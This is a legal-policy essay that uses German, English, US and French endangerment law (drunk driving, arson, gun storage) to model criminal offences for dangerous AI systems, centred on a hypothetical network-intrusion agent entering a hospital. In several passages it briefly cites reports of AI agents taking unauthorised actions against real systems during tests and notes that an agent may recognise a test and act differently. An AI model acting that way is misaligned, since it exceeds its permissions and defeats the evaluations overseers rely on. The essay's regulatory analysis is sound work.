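# Abstract and concrete endangerment offences as a model for AI red lines

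## How endangerment differs from possession and from harm

An endangerment offence is a crime of creating danger, whether or not harm follows. More familiar crimes, such as murder, wounding and theft, involve a loss that somebody has already suffered. Criminal codes also contain many endangerment offences, and *Crimes of Endangerment* (2022) compares how German and English law handle them. German scholars in particular have sorted these offences into types. Their categories are relevant to AI companies and governments, which now face the question of what a rule should forbid when a computer system could do grave damage but has so far done none.

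### Four types of offence

Every offence of this sort exists to protect something, such as life, health or public safety. Lawyers call it the protected interest (in German, *Rechtsgut*). The types differ in how close the defendant must have come to damaging that interest, and so in what the prosecution must prove.

A person commits a possession offence by having a forbidden thing under their control. In English law, for example, it is an offence to hold a gun without the required licence. The prosecution only has to prove that the defendant had the gun and had no licence. An unlicensed owner is guilty even if she is as safe with a gun as any licence holder and knows it, a possibility that the legal philosophers Duff and Marshall (2015) point out in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*.

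For the other types Duff and Marshall supply a useful case. A driver takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road, with no idea whether anything is coming. Suppose the road is empty. Nobody was in danger, yet the driver gambled with the safety of anyone who might have been there, and German theorists class this as abstract endangerment: the law bans a type of conduct as generally dangerous, and the prosecution need not prove any danger in the case at hand. It proves the conduct. "There was nobody there" is no defence. (Drunk driving is the textbook example.)

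Now suppose another car is coming and the two miss each other by luck. This is concrete endangerment, where the prosecution must prove that a particular person, thing or public interest was actually in danger. Here, it would need evidence that the other car was there and of how near the two came. German law treats concrete endangerment as the more serious wrong. Driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison under section 316 of the Criminal Code, and up to five under section 315c if the driver thereby endangers life, limb or someone else's valuable property.

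If the cars collide and the other driver dies, prosecutors can charge a harm offence, a crime that is complete only when the harm has occurred. They then have to prove the death and that the driving caused it. The driver did the same thing in all three versions, which differ in whether another car was there and whether it got past safely.

Endangerment also differs from attempt, though both can leave the victim unhurt. Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* classes attempts as attacks, meaning actions that aim at harm. Someone who merely endangers others doesn't aim at harm but creates a significant risk of it, by an act or an omission, without caring about that risk as he should. He may well be relieved when no harm follows, whereas an attacker has failed. An AI company that cuts corners normally endangers people rather than attacking them, so the law of attempts is of little use against it.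 Some legal systems also lack a general offence of endangering people. The Model Penal Code, a template for American states, has one, but English law, as Duff describes it, punishes only particular forms of endangerment. Under a system like the English one, a legislature that wants to punish dangerous uses of AI has to create an offence that covers them.

The line between possession and abstract endangerment is less clear than these definitions suggest, because legislatures often ban a thing for what its owner might later do with it. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, treats underage possession of alcohol as abstract in two ways, since a young person may be mature and someone who has a bottle may never open it. *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) concludes that many offences of this kind are unfair, but excepts those that require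 a further intent and those aimed at a failure to safeguard a dangerous object. The second exception gives a workable dividing line. An offence is one of possession if having the thing is enough for guilt, and it moves towards endangerment if guilt also depends on how the owner keeps or uses the thing.

### What an AI red line is

An AI red line is a limit on AI systems, or on what people may do with them, that nobody is ever meant to cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, did much to popularise the phrase. It asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026, and it describes red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A use is something a person does with a system, such as mass surveillance, while a behaviour is something the system itself does. The World Economic Forum's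 *AI red lines* (2025) includes among its sample limits that AI systems must not break into computer systems, and holds that limits on behaviour should apply even when the action would serve a user's request.

Companies and regulators often work instead with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a rule or company policy requires safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that lower the danger from a capable system, such as containment, monitoring, training it to refuse, limits on access and protection against theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition at the time, under which reaching a threshold meant a meaningful rise in risk "if the model remains under the existing set of safeguards", and so a need for stronger ones. One such threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training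 make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy, as the *Global Call* quotes it, requires the company to halt further development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Under either policy, a company may have a very capable model, but it breaks the rule if it carries on without the protection that the model's abilities require. That already looks more like endangerment than possession. The thresholds are still rough, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as largely qualitative or based on capability alone.

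Capability also leaves out how a system tends to behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model may know how to teach someone to build a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. For a rule-maker, propensity is how often a system does something dangerous when it can. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' dangerous-propensity scores with a popular ranking of general ability and found the two largely unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of the ranking, had one of the worst propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked very high and scored much better. Newer models have replaced both, and one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result shows that a regulator cannot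 infer one measure from the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for researchers to assess both when they study systems that could undermine human control.

Public lists of red lines tend to mix possession-style bans with rules about conduct. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which leading scientists issued in Beijing in 2024, states that no AI system "should be able to" copy itself without human approval, and that none "should take actions" to increase its power unduly. A model that could copy itself without approval would breach the first limit even if it never did so, but it would breach the second only by acting. The first is therefore close to a possession ban, while the second is a rule about conduct. The examples in the *Global Call* are similarly mixed. It would prohibit even the development of systems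 that nobody could immediately shut down after losing control of them, but for cyber-offensive agents it would prohibit the "uncontrolled release", which makes the lack of safeguards part of the wrong.

Most existing AI prohibitions address uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers binding law, guidance and draft bills in the European Union and nineteen countries, excluding the United States and China. Of the 127 prohibitions it identifies, 90 address a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. None defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Schwab and colleagues argue that this matters for enforcement, because evaluators can test a capability before release, whereas authorities can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome only after misconduct or harm. A ban on running a capable system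 without safeguards would avoid this problem because, although it regulates a company's conduct, an inspector could find the breach before any harm occurred.

### One example in five stages

A single example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks.

1. The company holds the model. It keeps it locked away and never runs it.
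2. The company stores the weights badly. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run it.
3. The company runs the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, with internet access and with its safeguards off.
4. The agent enters a hospital's network. By luck nothing fails.
5. Equipment in the hospital fails and patients are hurt.

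The stages are ordered by how close they are to harm, but a company can skip one. A company with excellent protection against theft may still go straight from stage 1 to stage 3. Stage 4 is also plausible. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

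A possession rule applies at stage 1, so the state could act before any accident and the prosecution would have little to prove. Schwab and colleagues add that a model's capabilities are fixed in training and pass to every system that others build on it, which is a reason to intervene early. A ban on having the model at all may be right for some abilities, as the Beijing signatories evidently thought it was for self-copying systems. But it works badly as a general rule, because a company that kept its model on a disconnected machine in a vault would commit the same offence as one that released its model onto the internet, although almost all the danger comes from the release. The forbidden object is also harder to describe than a gun, which police officers can recognise. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw a trade-off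 between making a red line concrete and keeping it close to the abstract risk behind it. He was talking about AI that improves itself, but a lawmaker trying to define "dangerously capable model" would face the same problem.

Under a harm rule, the company commits no crime until stage 5, even though it has already taken all the same steps at stage 4. Punishing only harm may also deter too little in the gravest cases. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. That goes too far, since the threat of punishment can deter people who want to avoid prison. But the threat is weak against a company that honestly thinks the disaster very unlikely, and empty if nobody would be able to enforce it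 afterwards. Smaller harms can be irreversible too, such as a patient's death or the leak of a model. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that risks spread irreversibly once a model's weights are out, partly because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

That last point is a reason to go back to stage 2. Poorly secured weights hurt nobody until a thief takes them, much as a gun left in a parked car hurts nobody until somebody breaks in and uses it. But once the thief has the weights, the company can no longer control whether anyone reaches stage 3.

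The question is whether the law should step in at stage 2, 3 or 4. An offence set at stage 2 would catch careless storage early, but it would also catch many companies that would never have suffered a theft. At stage 3 the prosecution would have to prove what the model could do, that the company ran it, and that the safeguards were off. This is abstract endangerment, as in the example of the blind corner with an empty road beyond it. Concrete endangerment would require proof that the agent reached the hospital, and perhaps more, because an agent that reached only the billing records may have put no patient in danger. The World Economic Forum's sample limit against breaking into computer systems would also apply at stage 4, but regardless of where in the network the agent went.

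A government could apply this definition of danger without prison sentences, by attaching it to a licence, an administrative fine or an order to switch a system off. Italy has chosen criminal law, with a new Article 437-bis of its penal code on omitted AI safety measures. Duff and Marshall treat the prevention of harm as a reason to regulate conduct, and making a breach of the regulation criminal as a separate step. The *Global Call* expects a mix of a treaty, national licensing and audits with penalties, and an international body to verify compliance. States can also draw a line by political agreement alone. In November 2026, according to the US government, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained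 how this would work.

The choice of instrument affects whether anyone notices a breach. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 27 specify no means of detection. They attribute this to the fact that such bans usually appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation. Conditional bans mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors. At stages 2 and 3 there is no victim to complain, and at stage 4 the hospital may never learn of the intrusion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres touched on this gap on 23 November 2026, when he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

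## Concrete endangerment: proving that someone was actually in danger

Section 315c of the German Criminal Code, on endangering road traffic, lists the kinds of bad driving that can lead to a conviction, including failing to keep to the right where visibility is poor, such as at a blind corner. In the official English translation on juris, a legal database, the list ends with the words "and thereby endangers". Those words make this a concrete endangerment offence.

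### What the prosecution has to prove

The first requirement is met if the driver was unfit to drive because of drink, drugs, or a mental or physical deficiency. A fit driver meets it only by committing one of seven listed faults, such as ignoring right of way, overtaking improperly or going too fast at a junction, and only if the violation was gross and the driver careless. On an empty road, a drunk driver still commits the lesser offence in section 316, but a sober driver who cuts the blind corner would normally face no more than a fine for a traffic violation.

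The prosecution must then point to a particular person or thing that was in danger. That person can be a passenger, according to a March 2025 ruling in the online law journal HRRS, although in that case the trial court had not shown that the passenger was in danger. Property must be of significant value, which has to be shown with figures. The BGH (2017), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, overturned the conviction of a man who had failed to give way to a police car, partly because the trial court had not stated what the police car was worth or how much damage it had nearly suffered. In a ruling on the database Omnilex (2012), the same court used a minimum of 750 euros. The BGH (2025) held in May of that year that the stolen car a thief is driving does not count as endangered property.

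The word "thereby" requires a causal link between the conduct and the danger, and a case can fail on that alone. In a Bavarian case used to teach this point at Universität Bonn, the driver was far too drunk to drive and had helped to cause an accident, but the court acquitted him under section 315c because the accident did not result from his drunkenness. The BGH's *Gefährdung des Straßenverkehrs* (2018), a ruling on improper overtaking, likewise required the danger to come from the overtaking fault itself.

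The last element is fault. The five-year maximum applies to a driver who endangers someone deliberately, while one who does so negligently faces up to two years. Knowing that drunk driving is dangerous does not make the danger deliberate. A BGH ruling (Omnilex, 2026) concerned a drunk driver who had a head-on collision. The trial court found he had known that, at about 130 km/h, even small errors could seriously endanger others. The BGH held that this was not enough to show that he had endangered anyone deliberately. He must also have known of circumstances that made a near-accident a likely possibility, and have at least resigned himself to it.

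### The near-accident test

Section 315c does not define danger, so the courts have defined it themselves. They look for a *Beinahe-Unfall*, a near-accident, after which an uninvolved observer would say that everyone had been lucky to escape harm. The BGH (2025) requires facts to support that impression. The driving must have been more than generally dangerous. It must have created a critical situation in which a specific person or thing was so unsafe that only chance decided whether harm followed. The court judges this after the event, based on general experience of life.

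*Lösungsskizze Fall 41 44 Straßenverkehrsdelikte* (Kunovic, Schäfer and Thomas, 2024) takes law students at Freiburg through a simple case of concrete endangerment. A drunk driver weaves about and knocks down a cyclist, who gets up unhurt. The driver is unfit to drive because of alcohol, and the cyclist falls because the driver cannot steer straight, so the drunkenness causes the danger. The danger is concrete because the cyclist is a specific person who could easily have been injured in the fall and escaped injury by luck.

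The case that failed sounds more dramatic. A man was smuggling eleven people into Germany in the back of a van when border police tried to stop him. He fled at up to 160 km/h, drove through a village at 100 km/h or more, and overtook a car on a bend although he could see traffic coming. The oncoming driver braked hard and swerved into the entrance of a car park. Police officers following the van thought he had avoided a crash "just in the last second".

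The BGH set the conviction aside on a separate, procedural ground, but it warned the new trial court that these findings did not prove a near-accident. The first trial court had not established how fast the two vehicles were going, how hard the oncoming driver braked, or how far away he was when he swerved. Its findings about an earlier moment, when the van had seemed about to tip over with its passengers inside, were also insufficient, because it had recorded neither the radius of the bend nor the angle at which the van leaned. The BGH did not say that anyone had been safe, and the new court could fill the gaps if evidence existed.

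In *Konkrete Gefahr beim gefährlichen Eingriff in den Straßenverkehr* (2025), a ruling under the neighbouring section 315b, the BGH accepted that a trial court need not always give exact distances and speeds to establish a concrete danger. It listed full emergency braking, a swerve that the driver could no longer control, and a massive loss of control among the signs of a near-accident.

The defendant in that case had thrown a stolen bicycle off a bridge onto a motorway. The first driver, a few seconds away, changed lanes, braked hard and sounded his horn to warn the traffic behind him. The second driver swerved when the bicycle was still about fifty metres ahead. The BGH found no concrete danger, reasoning that "hard" braking was not full braking and that a driver with the presence of mind to warn others seemed to be in control. The court reduced the traffic offence to an attempt, but the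 defendant's sentence of six years and nine months stood because he was also guilty of attempted murder.

The same ruling holds that a victim's unusually good reactions do not rule out danger, yet the first driver's good reactions helped to defeat the charge. These points are consistent only if his reaction is evidence of how much time and room he had. A prosecutor could not count on convicting an AI company of attempt instead, because the bicycle thrower had accepted that somebody might die, while a company that cuts corners usually hopes and expects that nobody will.

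### Three other ways to write the offence

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, the American template, is broader. Under it, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. "Places" covers the near miss, and "may place" seems to cover the empty road as well, provided that the driver consciously disregarded the chance of meeting someone. Courts have not always read the wording so broadly. Pennsylvania had adopted it, but in *Trowbridge* (1978) a court there held that merely appearing able to inflict harm was not enough. The section also protects only people, so an AI agent that nearly wiped out a company's accounts would fall outside it. Duff notes that neither English law nor the Code has a general offence of endangering property, though both have special rules for fires and explosions.

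English law reaches a similar result through an offence of damaging property. Under section 1(2) of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person commits an aggravated offence if they damage property intending the damage to endanger life, or being reckless about whether it would. Some damage must occur, but nobody's life has to have actually been in danger.

In *Parker*, a lodger set fire to his landlady's sofa while she was out. She disliked her council house, and he hoped the council would have to rehouse her. The house shared a wall with the one next door, but he argued that he had endangered nobody because the neighbours were not at home. A German court applying the near-accident test would have had to consider this defence seriously. It failed in England because the prosecution did not need to prove that anyone's life had actually been in danger. In the earlier case of *Sangha*, the Court of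 Appeal had asked what risk would have been obvious to an ordinary prudent bystander when the fire began, without hindsight or expert knowledge of the building's construction. English judges have since made recklessness depend on the defendant's own awareness of the risk, but the prosecution still does not need to prove actual danger.

French law requires more for both the danger and the conduct. Article 223-1 of the Criminal Code punishes someone who directly exposes another person to an immediate risk of death, or of injury likely to cause mutilation or permanent disability. The person must have done so through an obviously deliberate breach of a particular duty of care or safety that a statute or regulation imposes. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros.

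General carelessness is therefore not enough in France, and the prosecutor must identify a rule that the defendant broke before arguing about the danger. If an AI developer ignored its own published safety policy, Article 223-1 would be of little use, because a company policy is neither a statute nor a regulation. A legislature or regulator would first have to lay down specific safeguards. The French model would then have an advantage over a bare ban on recklessness, because companies would know in advance what they had to do.

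### If nobody was hurt, was there a risk?

Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, raises a difficulty for any offence that requires an actual risk. When two cars nearly collide, everyone knows by the time of the trial that they missed each other. Somebody who had known every relevant fact beforehand, including the grip of the tyres and the reactions of both drivers, would have put the probability of a crash at zero. A probability between zero and one only makes sense for someone who is missing information.

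It is hard to decide whose information to use in assessing the risk. If we use the defendant's, the risk depends on what he believed, and a nervous person who wrongly thinks a harmless act is dangerous creates a risk by thinking so. But many endangerment offences, including most of those modelled on section 211.2, are supposed to punish risks that exist whatever the defendant thinks.

Westen proposes that instead of estimating probability, the court should ask how readily it can imagine conditions under which the same conduct would have caused the harm. If the oncoming driver had left home a second earlier, the cars would have collided. The danger was real because so small a change would have led to the collision.

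Westen's account of the near miss is convincing and matches how people talk about close calls, but it is less clear about which counterfactuals count. Parker's neighbours could easily have stayed at home that day, so on Westen's account he endangered them, even though a German court would find that nobody was there to endanger. In such a case, the counterfactual test turns a concrete offence into something close to an abstract one.

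A 2021 German ruling, reproduced by Omnilex (2021), is a harder case. A driver skidded close to pedestrians while turning at a junction, and the car's electronic stability control brought it back into line. The trial court reasoned that the system could not have prevented a collision if the driver had gone very slightly faster or taken a slightly tighter line. The BGH nevertheless held that this described only a potential danger, and that the actual driving had not turned it into a near-accident.

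The Bonn lecturers distinguish two situations in which only chance prevented harm. In the first, somebody had to take an unusual measure that might have failed because it depended on their skill. In the second, a slight change in the accidental circumstances would have led to an injury. The stability-control case does not seem to fit the second situation, because the trial court changed the defendant's own speed and steering. Supposing that a pedestrian had stood one step to the left would have been different, since the driver had no control over that. A sensible rule for counterfactuals would therefore be to hold the defendant's conduct fixed and vary only what he left to chance. The BGH did not state this rule, but it would explain the result, and it prevents a court from convicting someone because slightly worse driving would have caused an injury.

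Relying on imagination is also a problem. Films have helped make a killer robot easier to picture than a faulty software update. It would be safer to ask what a reasonable person would have feared on the evidence available at the time. In ordinary cases this question would probably give the same answer as Westen's, but with an unfamiliar technology it directs the court to test results and engineering evidence instead of whatever the judges find vivid.

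### From the road to the hospital network

A legislature could model an AI offence on section 315c by punishing anyone who runs a capable system without the required safeguards and thereby endangers someone's life. The prosecution would lose at stage 3 of the running example, where the company releases its hacking agent onto the internet with the safeguards off. The BGH (2011) considered a similar case, in which a defendant had cut into a car's brake hose. This made the roads generally less safe, but the trial court's findings did not show that any particular person or thing had come so close to harm that only chance decided whether it happened. Switching off a safeguard, like cutting the hose, is serious but does not by itself prove a concrete danger.

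The agent's ability to reach millions of systems does not help the prosecution. Suppose ten million patients each face a one-in-a-million chance of death. On average ten of them will die, and if the risks are independent, at least one death is almost certain. But no individual patient has had a near-accident, and the prosecutor cannot say who the ten would have been. The concrete test works worst when a danger is large in total but spread thinly across many people, as are many of the dangers people fear from AI.

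Article 237 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* raises the maximum prison sentence from three years to ten when someone knowingly endangers the lives of many people by disrupting public traffic, but the prosecution still has to prove the danger to those people. A better solution is to protect a different interest. Section 317 of the German code punishes anyone who endangers the operation of a public telecommunications system by damaging or altering equipment that serves it. An AI offence could protect the operation of hospitals or power grids in the same way. The prosecutor would then have to show that a hospital nearly stopped working, without having to identify a patient who nearly died.

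At stage 4 the agent has entered the hospital's network, so investigators at least have somewhere to look for an endangered person. The BGH held in a street-racing case on Omnilex (2022) that being close to the danger is not enough. By the same reasoning, a patient is not in concrete danger merely because her ventilator shares a network with the agent. Investigators would need to establish which machines the agent could control, what commands it sent, who depended on those machines at that moment, and why nothing failed. These facts correspond to the speeds and distances missing from the smuggler's case. A nurse's sincere belief that the ward narrowly avoided harm would not replace them, just as the police officers' impression did not replace the missing measurements.

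Much of this evidence would be in the company's own logs, so an offence of this kind must also require the company to keep them. Causation could also be hard to prove. If the missing safeguards would not have stopped this particular intrusion, the company can argue, like the drunk driver in Bavaria, that its fault did not create the danger.

### Luck or a safeguard that worked

The hardest part of stage 4 is the phrase "by luck nothing fails", because companies will say that it was not luck. The stability-control ruling supports them where an automatic protection worked. If the hospital had isolated its medical equipment from the rest of the network and the agent could not get through, the patients were never in concrete danger. But if a technician happened to be working late, noticed something odd and pulled out a cable, the danger was real, because under the street-racing ruling a last-minute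 rescue or some other sudden turn does not cancel it.

Many AI safeguards fall between the two. Suppose a monitoring program blocks a dangerous command. If it catches 999 out of 1,000 such commands, it resembles the stability control. If it catches only 600, the patients were safe partly by chance, even though the program worked as intended. A court would need to know the failure rate, and a statute would ideally specify who has to prove it. It seems fair to put that burden on the company, which built or chose the safeguard and has the test data.

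In the example, the company had switched off its own safeguard, and the hospital's safeguard protected the patients. The German test does not obviously take account of whose safeguard it was, because it depends on whether the patients were in danger. Under *Sangha*, by contrast, a defendant gains nothing from a protective feature that an ordinary bystander would not have known about. The English approach is preferable for AI operators, because otherwise the most reckless company would escape liability whenever its victim happened to be well defended.

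Investigators may be able to rerun an AI incident, which they cannot do with the smuggler's drive. They could restart the agent from a saved state in a copy of the hospital's network and count how often equipment fails. If it failed in 400 runs out of 1,000, it would be hard to maintain that the patients had been safe. The copy would have to resemble the hospital closely, and the agent would have to behave as it did the first time, which is uncertain because it may recognise a test. The experiment would also measure something slightly different, namely how often incidents like this one would cause harm rather than how near this one came to it. It would still be better evidence than an onlooker's impression.

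### Can anyone prove a danger with no precedent?

The German test relies on general experience of life, and most people have experience of cars. An intrusion into a hospital is less familiar, but engineers could explain to a court how ventilators and infusion pumps fail. The AI disasters that worry people most, such as a system escaping human control and killing large numbers of people, have never happened, so a court would have no direct experience of them to rely on.

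In 2026 some people who want to stop AI companies from building such systems asked whether building them is already illegal. They start from accepted cases of reckless endangerment: a driver who takes an unwilling passenger on a police chase, someone who fires a gun towards a place where people might be, a builder who uses substandard materials in a bridge. They think AI companies, like the builder, are doing shoddy work on a safety-critical system. To persuade a court of this, they would point to murders and suicides that chatbots have allegedly encouraged, and compare a poorly controlled AI to a dangerous animal whose owner has failed to restrain it.

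Even its supporters accept that the bar in the United States seems high and that people who know more about the law are pessimistic. American courts dislike speculating about what might kill people, and prefer to stop defendants from repeating roughly what has killed people before. People can dispute how close the resemblance must be. A chase in a van is obviously like a chase in a car, and a chase in a boat probably is too, but it is far from obvious that training an AI model is like building a bad bridge. Supporters think a case could be won if the facts about AI and its risks were widely known and acknowledged, which implies that they are not yet.

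The bridge comparison is the best part of the argument, and German law has a matching offence. Under section 319, a builder who violates generally accepted good engineering practice, and thereby endangers someone's life or limb, faces up to five years in prison. But the offence works because engineers largely agree on how to build a bridge and can calculate when one is close to collapse. AI developers have no comparable settled practice, and nobody can calculate how near a given model came to escaping control. Past deaths connected with chatbots help little with this problem, because they involve a different mechanism. Florida's Attorney General is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in planning a shooting at Florida State University. That case also helps little, because two people died and prosecutors therefore do not have to prove a danger that never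 led to harm.

Reckless endangerment is a crime, so a prosecutor generally has to bring the case. A worried citizen who wanted to sue would have to use civil claims such as public nuisance. A prosecutor would have better prospects with a documented intrusion into a hospital than with the risk of human extinction, because although "may place" in section 211.2 relaxes the need for an actual victim, a jury would still have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was more than speculation.

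## Abstract endangerment: drunk driving, arson and unsafe storage

A prosecutor can prove an abstract endangerment offence without proving a near-accident. This makes the trial easier, because the court only has to decide whether the defendant did what the statute describes. But the statute is harder to draft, because courts will convict people who put nobody at risk if the description is too wide, and dangerous people can avoid the offence by doing something slightly different if it is too narrow.

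### Drunk driving

In Gesetze im Internet's official translation of the *German Criminal Code*, section 316 covers anyone who drives a vehicle in traffic when alcohol or other intoxicants have made them unable to drive safely. The one-year maximum sentence applies even to a driver who negligently fails to realise how drunk he is. More serious offences such as section 315c take precedence, but section 316 still applies to people like the drunk driver in Bavaria, whose accident was not caused by his drinking.

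The prosecution still has to prove that the driver's condition was dangerous, but not that he put anyone in danger. According to Polizei Bielefeld's *Even small amounts are dangerous*, a driver can be prosecuted with a blood alcohol level as low as 0.3 per mille if the alcohol makes him show signs of impairment, break traffic rules or cause an accident. A court can often establish his condition without knowing whether anyone else was nearby.

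The description also excludes some drunk drivers. "In traffic" means on roads and other places open to the public, so someone who drives drunk around his own fenced field does not commit the offence. "Vehicle" includes bicycles, though another legislature might choose otherwise. Polish law used to treat drunk cycling as a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. *Absolute und Relative Fahrunsicherheit* (2016) records that Poland downgraded it to a regulatory offence in November 2013. The legislature had changed its mind about which dangerous conduct deserved a criminal conviction, and nobody had to show that cycling had become safer.

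### Setting fire to an empty house

Under section 306a(1), a person who sets fire to a building, ship or hut that serves as somebody's home faces at least one year in prison. A Constitutional Court decision quotes the wording (Omnilex, 2010). The offence requires some damage, since the building has to burn or the fire has to destroy at least part of it. But the severe penalty is meant to protect people who might be inside, and the prosecution need not prove that anyone was.

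BGH (2013) shows how broadly abstract endangerment can apply. A man lived in a rented bungalow with his partner and her two children. One morning, after they had gone out, he set fire to things in a bedroom to claim on the household insurance. He closed the bedroom door to limit the damage and left. When he came back about 45 minutes later, the fire brigade had already put the fire out. The insurer eventually paid him about 16,300 euros.

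The trial court convicted him of ordinary arson and fraud but not of the graver offence, because he had known for certain that nobody else was in the house. The BGH rejected that reasoning. The legislature wanted to protect homes absolutely, as the centre of people's lives, and it does not matter whether anyone was in or whether the arsonist had checked. (The BGH sent the whole case back for a new trial, partly because the findings did not show whether the ceiling itself had burned or only its cladding.)

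In a judgment of April 1975, however, the BGH had considered an exception for small huts or houses that a person can take in at a glance, if the arsonist had used "absolutely reliable, gapless measures" to make sure that the fire could not endanger anyone's life. The court left open whether the exception existed, both then and in later cases. In 2013 it still did not have to decide, because the defendant had walked away and could no longer control whether his family came home early or somebody else came to the house.

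An arsonist who commits the graver offence under section 306a to make another crime possible, such as insurance fraud, faces at least five years in prison under section 306b. The BGH acknowledged that this minimum might raise doubts about whether the sentence is proportionate to guilt, but it refused to read section 306a narrowly to avoid the minimum. It held that the choice belonged to the legislature.

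A ruling from August 2021 extended the same logic to a flat that an earlier fire had already made unusable. According to the case note from FAU (2021), the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, a second fire there still falls under section 306a(1) because it may endanger other residents, rescuers, and people who go on living in a flat that a sensible occupant would have left.

German law adds concrete endangerment offences to this abstract one. Section 306a(2) requires proof that a fire put somebody in danger of injury to their health, and a ruling in HRRS allows a court to convict an arsonist under both subsections for the same fire. Another ruling in HRRS holds that section 306b(2) no. 1 requires the abstract danger to have become a concrete danger of death. The prosecution can therefore still seek a conviction for the abstract offence if its evidence of a near miss turns out to be weak.

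### Leaving a gun unlocked

A badly stored gun is further from causing harm than a drunk driver or a burning house, because someone else must first find and misuse it. Section 36(1) of the German Weapons Act still places a comprehensive duty on owners. According to a Saxon higher administrative court decision published by Justiz Sachsen, they must take the precautions needed to stop weapons and ammunition from going missing or unauthorised people from taking them.

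A breach of this duty is not automatically a crime. Section 52(3) no. 7a, as reproduced on the legal publisher Haufe's site, applies when an owner fails to take a prescribed precaution for a firearm, or takes it wrongly or too late, "and thereby causes the danger" that a gun or ammunition goes missing or that somebody gets at it without authority. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. The prosecution must therefore prove a danger of loss or unauthorised access, but not that anyone was likely to be shot.

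The offence therefore requires a concrete danger of losing control of the gun, but only an abstract danger to human life. The wording leaves open how close the owner must come to losing control. A pistol in an unlocked drawer in a shared flat is an easy case, because any flatmate could pick it up. If the drawer is in a remote cabin and only the owner has a key, he can argue that he broke the storage rules without causing the danger that the section requires.

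The offence also appears to require intent. German law punishes negligence only where a statute provides for it, and the negligence clause in section 52(4) covers numbers 1 to 7, 8, 9 and 10 of subsection 3, but not 7a. An owner who forgets to lock the cabinet therefore does not commit this crime, although forgetting is probably one of the most common reasons guns are left unlocked. In July 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposed heavier penalties for illegal dealings with semi-automatic pistols. Its bill, *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Waffengesetzes* (2026), would not change the storage offence.

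Licensing authorities deal with many of the remaining cases. They can withdraw a licence from an owner they consider unreliable. According to the VG Würzburg's *Waffenrechtliche Unzuverlässigkeit wegen Verstoßes gegen Aufbewahrungspflichten* (2025), the breach need not have put the public in concrete danger. The owner in the Saxon case argued unsuccessfully that his wife had never had unhindered access on her own and that other relatives held hunting licences. The administrative rule is thus closer to pure abstract endangerment than the criminal one, and the authority has much less to prove.

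Storage duties tend to grow, because a strong cabinet gives little protection if the key hangs beside it. In August 2023 the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia held that owners must store the key as securely as the guns. The state's criminal police office (LKA NRW) then published a guide for owners, *FAQ Urteil OVG NRW zu den Anforderungen an Waffenschränke* (2024). The ruling makes sense for security, but many practitioners object that neither the Act nor the regulation under it mentions keys, so an owner could have followed every written instruction and still been in breach.

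### Do storage laws save lives?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in the United States, where many states have child-access-prevention laws. These laws punish adults who let children get hold of guns. Some apply whenever a child was likely to reach the gun, while others apply only once the child has picked it up or hurt somebody with it. Some cover negligent storage, and others cover only recklessly giving a child a gun.

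*Reexamining the Association Between Child Access Prevention Gun Laws and Unintentional Shooting Deaths of Children* (Webster and Starnes, 2000) compared accidental shooting deaths among children in fifteen states before and after these laws took effect. Deaths fell by 17% overall. Most of the decline came from Florida, which allowed felony prosecutions and saw a fall of 51%. The other fourteen states together showed no statistically significant effect.

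Later studies covered longer periods. *Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children Aged 0 to 14 Years* (Azad, Monuteaux, Rees and colleagues, 2020) compared states between 1991 and 2016. Laws against negligent storage were associated with about 13% fewer gun deaths in that age group, but laws limited to recklessness were not associated with a reduction. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws Regulating Firearm Access and Use* (Schell, Cefalu, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) examined gun deaths at all ages from 1970 to 2016. It estimated that child-access laws had reduced deaths by about 6% six years after taking effect, with a 97% probability that there was some reduction.

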